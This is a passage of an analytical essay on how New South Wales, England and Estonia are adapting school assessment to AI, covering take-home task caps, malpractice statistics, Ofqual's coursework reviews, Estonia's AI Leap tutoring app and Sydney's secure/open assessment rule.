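In England, most GCSEs (taken at about sixteen) and A levels (at about eighteen) are assessed entirely by exams. Among the exceptions, the regulator, Ofqual, is mainly worried about A-level history and English. Extended writing counts for 20 per cent of the marks in these subjects and can include essays of up to 4,000 words (Booth, 2026, *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI*). The pupils' own teachers mark this work, and the exam boards check samples.

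### One task, worth at most 15 per cent

NESA's *Formal assessment programs and tasks* (2026) allows schools only one take-home task per course, worth at most 15 per cent of the school-based mark. School-based tasks count for 50 of the 100 marks in the final result, so the take-home task counts for at most 7.5. If a pupil would score 60 per cent on that task alone and 90 per cent with a chatbot, using the chatbot would add up to 30 per cent of 7.5, or 2.25 marks, before NESA's adjustment. If her school had previously given take-home tasks 40 per cent of its marks, she would have gained 6. An A-level history pupil in England can still gain 6 marks from the same 30-point improvement on take-home work.

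Making a task worth less should tempt fewer pupils to misuse AI, but Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note for exam boards, warns that very low stakes can also encourage misuse, because pupils may think using AI on such a task is acceptable.

NESA defines an in-school task as one that pupils complete in a classroom, in a formal written exam or under teacher-approved monitoring. Every other task is a take-home task. The distinction depends on supervision, so an essay written over four lessons counts as in-school, and pupils in distance education can do in-school tasks at home if someone monitors them. The definition does not cover where pupils prepare. Schools normally give two weeks' written notice of a task, including its type and what it will assess. A pupil who can guess the question could memorise a chatbot's answer and write it out in class.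 She would learn something from memorising it, but the mark would overstate how well she can argue.

Fourteen Year 12 courses with major projects or practical exams are exempt:

- **Arts:** Visual Arts, Dance, Drama, Music 1, Music 2 and Music Extension
- **Technology:** Design and Technology, Industrial Technology, and Textiles and Design
- **Humanities and science:** Aboriginal Studies, Society and Culture, History Extension, English Extension 2 and Science Extension

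In Year 11, the same courses are exempt, except the four extension courses. Most of the exemptions make sense, because a teacher can watch a pupil rehearse a dance or build a table. History Extension and English Extension 2 are harder to defend, because pupils in these courses can produce long pieces of writing, the kind of work that most worries England's regulator. Schools have to certify major projects, but penalties for non-certification have not increased since chatbots arrived. NESA's *Historical malpractice data* lists 95 penalised projects in 2020 and 80 in 2025, so either supervision is keeping AI out of these projects or teachers cannot detect it.

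### From moratorium to cap

On 10 August 2026 the state's education minister, Prue Car, ordered a review of AI in schools and asked NESA to consider a moratorium on unsupervised take-home tasks in the meantime, according to Michael West Media's *‘Act now’: assessment overhaul to curb AI in schools* (2026). She wanted the moratorium to start in October, when the next group of pupils would begin Year 12. NESA advised a cap instead, which the government announced on 1 September. Information Age (2026), an Australian technology magazine, called the cap a compromise.

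The cap applies to pupils who began Year 12 in October 2026, and to Year 11 from the start of 2027. NESA's board will consider separate advice for particular subjects from 2028. Teachers had little time to prepare, because NESA published the wording on 16 September and frequently asked questions on 24 September, and term began on 13 October.

Unlike a moratorium, the cap lets each course keep one piece of independent research or extended writing. But teachers still have to judge who wrote it. Under the new rules, they must award marks for pupils' own knowledge, skills and understanding and not for the use of AI, which is as hard as it was at Hingham and Adelphi.

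### What the malpractice figures measure

AACRAO's *Take-home assessments to be banned in radical HSC overhaul*, an American registrars' association's summary of press coverage, says that Car acted after a rise in misconduct, mostly involving AI. The latest counts do not show a rise. Schools in New South Wales recorded 1,302 cases of malpractice in school-based tasks in 2024. NESA's *Malpractice data* lists 1,270 offences for 2025, involving 1,152 pupils at 325 schools. Almost 75,000 pupils were due to sit the HSC exams in 2026. If about as many took the HSC in 2025, schools caught about 1.5 per cent of them.

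These counts include every kind of malpractice, and they depend on how many offences teachers notice and record. If pupils committed 13,020 offences in 2024 and schools recorded one in ten, the register would show 1,302. If they committed 25,400 in 2025 and schools recorded one in twenty, it would show 1,270. The official figure would have fallen slightly even though cheating had nearly doubled. The count can also rise when cheating does not. Craig Petersen, who led the state's secondary principals, said in AACRAO's *In Australia, cheating by HSC students leaps* that better detection could be part of the reason for a jump in an earlier set of figures.

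The register won't show whether the cap works either. Recorded offences will probably fall if pupils do fewer tasks at home, even if cheating on each remaining take-home task is as common as before. NESA could learn more from the marks for individual HSC tasks, which schools must keep for 24 months. If pupils do much better on take-home tasks than on in-school tasks, and any surviving records from before 2022 show a smaller gap, AI is a likely cause. The same comparison revealed the problem in the American maths records.

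England's figures are lower still. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier, among nearly 1.4 million pupils. Phones and other devices in exam rooms accounted for 2,225 of the 5,025 cases involving pupils. These figures include only cases that ended in a penalty, and most pupils had little or no written coursework where they could misuse AI. FE Week (2026) reported 320 AI cases in a group of vocational qualifications in 2024–25, more than three times Ofqual's count for summer 2025.

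### How English teachers vouch for coursework

The exam boards set common rules through their membership body, the Joint Council for Qualifications. A pupil signs a declaration that the coursework is her own, and her teacher signs to confirm it. A teacher who is not satisfied must not sign, and the work then earns no marks. The council's guidance on AI, first published in 2023, does not ban AI outright, but pupils who use it must say so, name the tool and keep a copy of their prompts and the output. They get no credit for the parts that AI produced, because these do not show what they can do.

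When a teacher discovers a problem before the pupil has signed, the school deals with it and need not report it to the board. The rule is humane because it lets a seventeen-year-old admit the problem and start again, but it also means that the national figures omit cases teachers catch early.

Teachers have a strong reason to avoid formal accusations. In about a fifth of the plagiarism cases penalised in 2025, the pupil lost the whole qualification or the chance to complete it, while in just over a third the pupil received a warning. Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, acknowledged teachers' dilemma in his November article for Schools Week. Teachers now have to watch for an unfamiliar style, unexpectedly good work or much longer essays than usual, then decide when to refer a pupil to the exam board, although a pupil who has worked hard can also show any of these signs.

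### The regulator's position

Ofqual's position became firmer during 2026. In March, its *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) asked the exam boards to authenticate work more rigorously and to improve deterrence and detection. Bauckham conceded that boards had detected relatively few cases, but said teachers were worried about the real extent of misuse. That week he told a conference that pupils had quietly admitted using AI for their work and asked him not to tell their teachers. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the joint rules allow some uses of AI. Ofqual has also been comparing pupils' exam results with their marks for long essays, and that comparison should be more informative.

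In April the head of Ofqual said that scrapping extended writing could "never be off the table" (Booth, 2026, *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss*). To keep it, he suggested that teachers could review the work with pupils at more checkpoints and sign it off each time, or that pupils could have to provide more references and footnotes. Checkpoints would help if pupils did some of the writing during them, but footnotes would do little now that AI systems can cite genuine sources.

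By July Bauckham was promising "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). He was speaking before the planned launch of V levels, a new set of vocational courses. In November he named unsupervised extended writing, in subjects such as A-level English and history, as the greatest concern. In its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), published the same day, Ofqual said that proposals for A-level history and the three A-level English subjects would follow soon and other subjects might be next. It did not say whether it would abolish the essays or have pupils write them under supervision.

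New South Wales limits the weight of take-home work in most courses but lets schools choose the task, and it exempts some long written projects. In England, Ofqual is singling out long written projects and is less worried about work such as painting, which pupils do in front of a teacher. Ofqual's approach matches the risk of AI misuse more closely, but the New South Wales rule is simpler to apply, since any teacher can tell whether a task is worth more than 15 per cent.

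### Practice at home remains exposed

Both policies protect the credibility of students' qualifications. Under the New South Wales cap, at least 92.5 per cent of an HSC result in an ordinary course comes from exams and supervised tasks, so an employer can trust the result even if the remaining task is no evidence of what the student can do.

Car and NESA's chief executive, Paul Martin, also want to protect learning, but the cap does much less for that. It applies only to formal assessment tasks, so pupils can still have a chatbot do the weekly exercises and practice essays meant to prepare them. Many pupils in the Chinese county outsourced their homework even though they sat closed-book exams every month and their university places depended on another. A distant exam is evidently a weak deterrent when homework is due tomorrow. Schools in New South Wales may do better if they replace take-home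 tasks with frequent small supervised ones, since pupils would find out sooner that they had not learned the material.

### What exams leave out

An exam can test whether a pupil knows the material and can use it in an argument at short notice. Suppose a pupil spends two months on an essay about why historians disagree over the causes of the English Civil War. She has to choose the books, notice that two historians read the same letters differently, and throw out a section when her argument fails. An exam could include two extracts for her to compare, but she would not have to find them.

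In its advice note, Ofqual tells exam boards to check whether a change made to keep AI out also changes what the assessment measures. If a board cuts off internet access, for example, pupils may no longer be able to show all their research skills. Moderators who concentrate on spotting AI may also have less time for their other checks. Ofqual mentions removing or replacing a task only where no effective and proportionate safeguard exists.

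GCSEs already rely heavily on written substitutes for practical work. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), a set of proposals for subjects taught from 2029, would assess geography fieldwork through an exam and give 20 per cent of science marks to written questions about experiments, which it calls "indirect assessment of practical skills". A pupil who can explain how to measure the acidity of a liquid may still be clumsy at doing it. Of the subjects in this first group, only art and design would be assessed entirely through coursework.

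Exams also have security problems. In its November letter, Ofqual also asked boards how they would deal with wearable devices, which increasingly contain AI, and told them to have invigilators trained to spot these devices by summer 2027. Glasses that can read a question paper would be a greater threat to the certificate than a take-home task worth 7.5 per cent.

### Who gains and who loses

Reducing coursework helps honest pupils most, especially those who used to lose places to classmates with AI-written essays. Pupils without a tutor or a well-educated parent may also benefit. Car complained that pupils were outsourcing their learning to tutors and classmates as well as to AI. Pupils can't get this help during a supervised task, though a tutor can still help them prepare. Teachers would also spend less time wondering whether pupils had done their own work.

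Limits on take-home work disadvantage pupils who write slowly, pupils writing in a second language and pupils who panic in exams. Timed writing in class also disadvantages the first two groups. Even with extra time, these pupils lose the chance to put a draft away and improve it a week later. Illness on exam day also does more harm to a pupil's result when exams count for more of it. Pupils may also reach university without ever having written anything long.

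These losses should be smaller in New South Wales than in an all-exam system. Schools there can replace take-home essays with oral tasks and process diaries as well as tests, according to Quarry in *Nation-leading AI rule change for students a step in the right direction*. The replacements will take up lesson time, as moving writing into the classroom already does. If schools mostly choose timed tests because these are easiest to mark, pupils will lose much of the variety that school-based assessment was meant to provide.

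### The case for keeping coursework

Matt Bower, who leads research on AI in schools at Macquarie University in Sydney, told Quarry that the cap was "a step that needed to be taken", but also wants teachers to redesign the remaining tasks. He favours tasks that assess the process and lead to a live performance, which is harder to fake than evidence of the process. In one of his examples, pupils in an English class write a poem themselves, show how they developed it, and may then use AI for the music.

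English universities are having the same argument, as their regulator has called on them to ensure the integrity of their assessments. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that they can do this without scrapping coursework and returning to traditional exams. Bauckham used the same metaphor in March, after people told him that many pupils learned a great deal from doing coursework and warned him not to remove it just because that was the easy option. That learning is a good reason to keep setting long essays, but it doesn't justify counting unsupervised ones towards a grade. A school could require the essay and comment on it without counting it towards the grade, though this would have the same drawbacks as ungraded homework.

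A-level history pupils could write the essay at home and then be marked on a supervised conversation about it, or on a short written defence of its argument. The conversations would take much less time than they would for an American teacher with 120 pupils. At ten minutes each, a class of 20 would take three hours and twenty minutes, and teachers would need to do this only once in a two-year course. Fairness between schools would be harder to achieve, because teachers would be questioning their own pupils and might be tempted to help them. Exam boards could listen to a sample of recordings.

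Ofqual does not object to assessment outside exams as such. In its GCSE proposals it is considering whether spoken English, which pupils perform in front of a teacher, should start to count directly towards their grades.

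## Estonia's decision to give pupils AI accounts

Estonia, a country of 1.36 million people, has given its upper secondary pupils a chatbot that is supposed to make them do their work themselves. New South Wales and England, by contrast, want less of a pupil's certificate to depend on work a chatbot could have done. The Estonian programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), started with teachers in August 2025 and reached pupils in late January 2026. Figures are now available on how much pupils use the chatbot and what they think of it, but not on whether they learn more.

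### Who decided it, and why

President Alar Karis initiated the programme, and the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced it in February 2025. The ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025) presents it as the successor to Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, quoted by Euronews (2025), justified the programme by saying that the country's competitiveness depends on preparing young people for AI. Ivo Visak (2025), who runs the foundation in charge, told the Estonian Academy of Sciences that the programme aims to help young people manage themselves in an age of AI, with equal access to the best tools.

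The main argument for AI Leap is that pupils had started using AI without waiting for their schools. In *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, programme manager Piret Oppi cites a study from early 2024 in which 90 per cent of upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning. Ten months later, she writes, 47 per cent of teachers had never used it in their work. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, the programme's founders did not think a ban was credible. They also feared that AI would widen the gap between pupils, because those with good study habits would use it to get ahead while others would rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

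That is a good argument against ignoring AI, but it doesn't show that a second chatbot will help. Pupils who have ordinary ChatGPT on their phones can still use it, so AI Leap will change how they do their homework only if they choose its chatbot over one that writes the essay for them.

### What pupils and teachers get

The first year covered about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers, at 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools. The ministry first negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the suppliers are OpenAI and Google. Teachers get free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini. Pupils get a free app called Iti, which OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the pupils' conversations. The budget for the year was €4 million, about €160 per pupil or teacher. The ministry provided half,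 and private sponsors such as the telecoms company Telia provided the rest.

Pupils had to wait until January because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in formal teaching until the law changed in December 2025. By then their teachers had spent several months preparing. *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that much of the training happens in study circles, where teachers at the same school meet once or twice a month to compare what they have tried. Teachers also get courses and teaching materials for their own subjects. Oppi argues that learning to write prompts is not enough. She wants teachers to look at how pupils reached an answer, including their questions, doubts and corrections. This works best in lessons, as does marking drafts.

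According to Apolitical, the public version of ChatGPT writes an essay about Greek gods when asked for one, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for Iti's behaviour, such as helping pupils plan, getting them to notice their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. The developers test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it doesn't meet them. Its answers are short, and it replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

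If Lena pasted her question about Ralph into the app, she would therefore get questions back. If she answered them, she might end up with an argument of her own, but she could also open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab. Even pupils who stay with the app may not learn more, since the Turkish pupils who practised with a hint-giving tutor did no better in the exam than those who practised without AI.

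### How many pupils use it

The most detailed figures come from the foundation's slides (TI-Hüpe, 2026) and cover the ChatGPT accounts in May 2026. The foundation wanted 80 per cent of those invited to open an account, and 60 per cent of account holders to use theirs each month.

| May 2026 | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) |
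| Used it that month | 5,705 (46% of accounts) | 2,113 (54% of accounts) |

Both groups missed both targets. Only 29 per cent of the invited pupils used the app in May, although nearly all of them had probably used some chatbot for schoolwork. Interest may have been fading. Apolitical reports that in March just under half of the pupils with accounts used the app every week. In May only 46 per cent of them used it at all, so the weekly share was lower unless the same pupils came back every week.

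Pupils who answered the foundation's spring survey were lukewarm about the app, giving it 3.07 for overall satisfaction against a target of 4.2. Some liked that it did not give answers away, and one compared it to an assistant teacher. The main complaints were that it asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Only 20 per cent were keen to recommend it, and the share who were unenthusiastic was 27.5 percentage points higher. Only 182 pupils replied, about 1.5 per cent of account holders, so the exact scores mean little. About 900 pupils had tested the app the previous autumn, and Apolitical describes their reaction as encouraging. Those early testers may have been more patient than the average pupil.

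Pupils who complain that the app asks too many questions may still be learning from them, but the complaints matter because pupils can stop using the app. The foundation plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in the 2026–27 school year. This could help if the app asks fewer questions of pupils who have already shown their working, but if it just gives answers sooner, Estonia will be paying for something close to what pupils had before.

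Helis Luks, a student on an internship with AI Leap, interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April. Her article *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) describes large differences between schools. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Many pupils had a low opinion of AI whatever its purpose, and some feared that using it would make them stupid or look unable to cope alone. Pupils said the app explained things well and made them think, but that its questions could be too easy and that it sometimes made things up. Some found its refusal to answer useful, while others were annoyed by it.

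These differences weaken the claim of equal access. By May, 154 schools had signed up for the teachers' accounts but only 130 for the pupils' app. AI Leap can distribute good guidance more fairly, but this depends on the school.

### Homework and essays

Teachers changed their homework more than their marking. The foundation surveyed 1,117 teachers in November and December 2025 and 880 in April and May 2026.

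| Because of AI, teachers had changed | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 66% | 71% |
| How they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| How they assess pupils | 29% | 31% |

The rise in the first row is probably too large to be due to chance, if the two groups of teachers were similar, but the rise in the last row could easily be due to chance. Neither rise can be confidently credited to AI Leap, because the first survey took place months after the training began and teachers in countries without such a programme have been changing their homework too. "Changed" could mean anything from dropping the take-home essay to adding a sentence about AI to the instructions.

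The low figure for assessment is more worrying. Teachers told Luks that their assessment methods might no longer be suitable, because every pupil can use an ordinary chatbot. Some were adapting their teaching, while others kept their old methods and tried to keep AI out of the classroom. Most of the schools had no clear policy on when pupils could use AI, and often left the decision to the teacher. Luks had seen the problem with old formats herself in 2024, before AI Leap existed. At a speech competition at Saaremaa Gymnasium, she noticed more and more speeches written with AI. The pupils had to perform in front of an audience, but they had written their speeches unsupervised.

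Accounts from individual schools are mostly about teachers' work. The adult upper secondary school in Pärnu took part in the programme's first year and has been trying to bring AI into its teaching. In September 2026 it joined a vocational centre headed by Anneli Entson. Entson describes AI in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) as a tool to make teachers' work easier and more efficient, and says teachers must be at least as good with it as their pupils. Her comments are not evidence that the school's pupils now write more of their essays themselves.

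### Objections to the programme

The foundation commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, which listed twelve risks. According to AI Leap's summary, a supplier could raise its prices until the app became a burden on the state budget, or the service could fail and disrupt teaching. A foreign company's app might also convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state, but an app built in Estonia could be worse and less secure.

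Markeviciute, who admires the programme, warns other governments against tying themselves to one company's product and praises Estonia for combining several. The praise fits the teachers, who have both ChatGPT and Gemini, better than the pupils, whose app depends on OpenAI. Estonia has some protection against that dependence. The Institute of the Estonian Language has begun testing how well different models handle Estonian language and culture, and the foundation could apply its 19 criteria to another company's model. If a rival model passed both tests, Estonia could credibly threaten to switch to it.

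The analysis also includes the risk that the app will undermine honest learning and the reliability of assessment. For most pupils the app adds little to that risk, because a pupil who wants a finished essay can get one faster elsewhere. The risk is greater for the minority who had not used AI before or felt uneasy about it. An account from the school may persuade them that using AI for homework is normal, and they may then switch to a chatbot that asks them fewer questions.

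The objection that Estonia acted before it had evidence is the hardest to answer. It gave the app to the whole country instead of a few schools so that no pupil would miss out. Other countries have even less reason to copy it before the results arrive. They might find it difficult anyway, Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu suggests in Education Technology Society's podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* The programme nevertheless expanded in September 2026 to vocational schools and a new group of tenth-graders, with a planned 38,000 more pupils. Teachers of younger pupils are getting training and tools, but their pupils are not getting the app, which makes Estonia closer to New York on this point than it first appears.

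### The study that could settle it

The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The researchers are combining pupils' chat logs with standardised tests and tracking motivation, persistence and study strategies. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a figure of nearly 20,000 pupils aged 16 to 18, while the foundation later gave a figure of more than 9,000 in its slides. The foundation expects interim results in the 2026–27 school year and the main results in 2027–28.

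Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what the comparison group gets, which matters because every school in Estonia was offered the app. If the trial compares two versions of the app, it can show which is better but not whether either is better than having no app. Schools are choosing between the app and the ordinary chatbots that pupils would mostly use without it, so they need a trial that compares those two.

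OpenAI is also helping to measure the effects of its own product. Its software identifies and scores "learning moments" in the chats, and pupils take some of the standardised tests inside ChatGPT. These methods may show how pupils work, but a pupil can have an excellent conversation with a tutor and forget it all within a month. OpenAI says the system can include exam scores if a partner provides them. Scores from supervised exams taken without AI would be by far the best evidence, and university researchers should analyse them independently of the company.

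### Sydney's rule for allowing AI

AI Leap provides a tool and training but leaves most of the rules to schools. In spring 2026, the programme held discussions with 950 pupils at 18 schools. Õpetajate Leht reported on them in an article headlined *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* ("Young people want clear agreements on using AI", 2026).

The University of Sydney has one of the most detailed rules, which divides assessments into secure and open. Secure assessments are supervised, and the teacher decides whether students may use AI in them. In open assessments, which include all the rest, students may use AI and the teacher cannot forbid it, so a lecturer who wants to know whether students can write without a chatbot has to supervise them.

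The reasoning is that a ban nobody can enforce penalises honest students. Suppose two equally able students would each get 60 for a take-home essay without a chatbot and 80 with one, and the essay counts for 20 per cent of the course. If the university bans AI and only one student obeys, she finishes the course 4 marks behind the other. If AI is allowed, both can use it, and the supervised 80 per cent of the course shows what each can do alone.

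Permission to use AI does not help a student who works alone because she wants the practice. She still loses the 4 marks, and would have to score 5 marks higher on the supervised work to make up for them. If the essay counted for only 10 per cent, she would lose 2 marks and need to gain just over 2. The system therefore rewards practice only if the open tasks carry little weight or the supervised ones depend heavily on the same skills.

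The rule suits schools better than universities in one respect, because teachers see sixteen-year-olds nearly every day and can supervise a short piece of writing without booking an exam hall. The rule would also spare them from arguing over whether Lena's rewritten essay was allowed. She could use the chatbot for her essay on Ralph in any of the three ways, then write about Piggy in class without it.

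The rule also assumes that students will use their freedom sensibly because a supervised test is coming. That is doubtful even for adults, and monthly exams did not stop many teenagers in the Chinese county from outsourcing their homework. A university can hold students responsible for choices that lead them to fail, but a school has more responsibility for the choices of a sixteen-year-old.

But the argument about honest students applies only to graded work. If a teacher asks pupils to do twenty ungraded equations without AI and half the pupils use it anyway, the others lose no marks and still get the practice. Schools can therefore adopt Sydney's rule for graded homework and still ask pupils to practise without AI, backing up the request with a short quiz the next morning.
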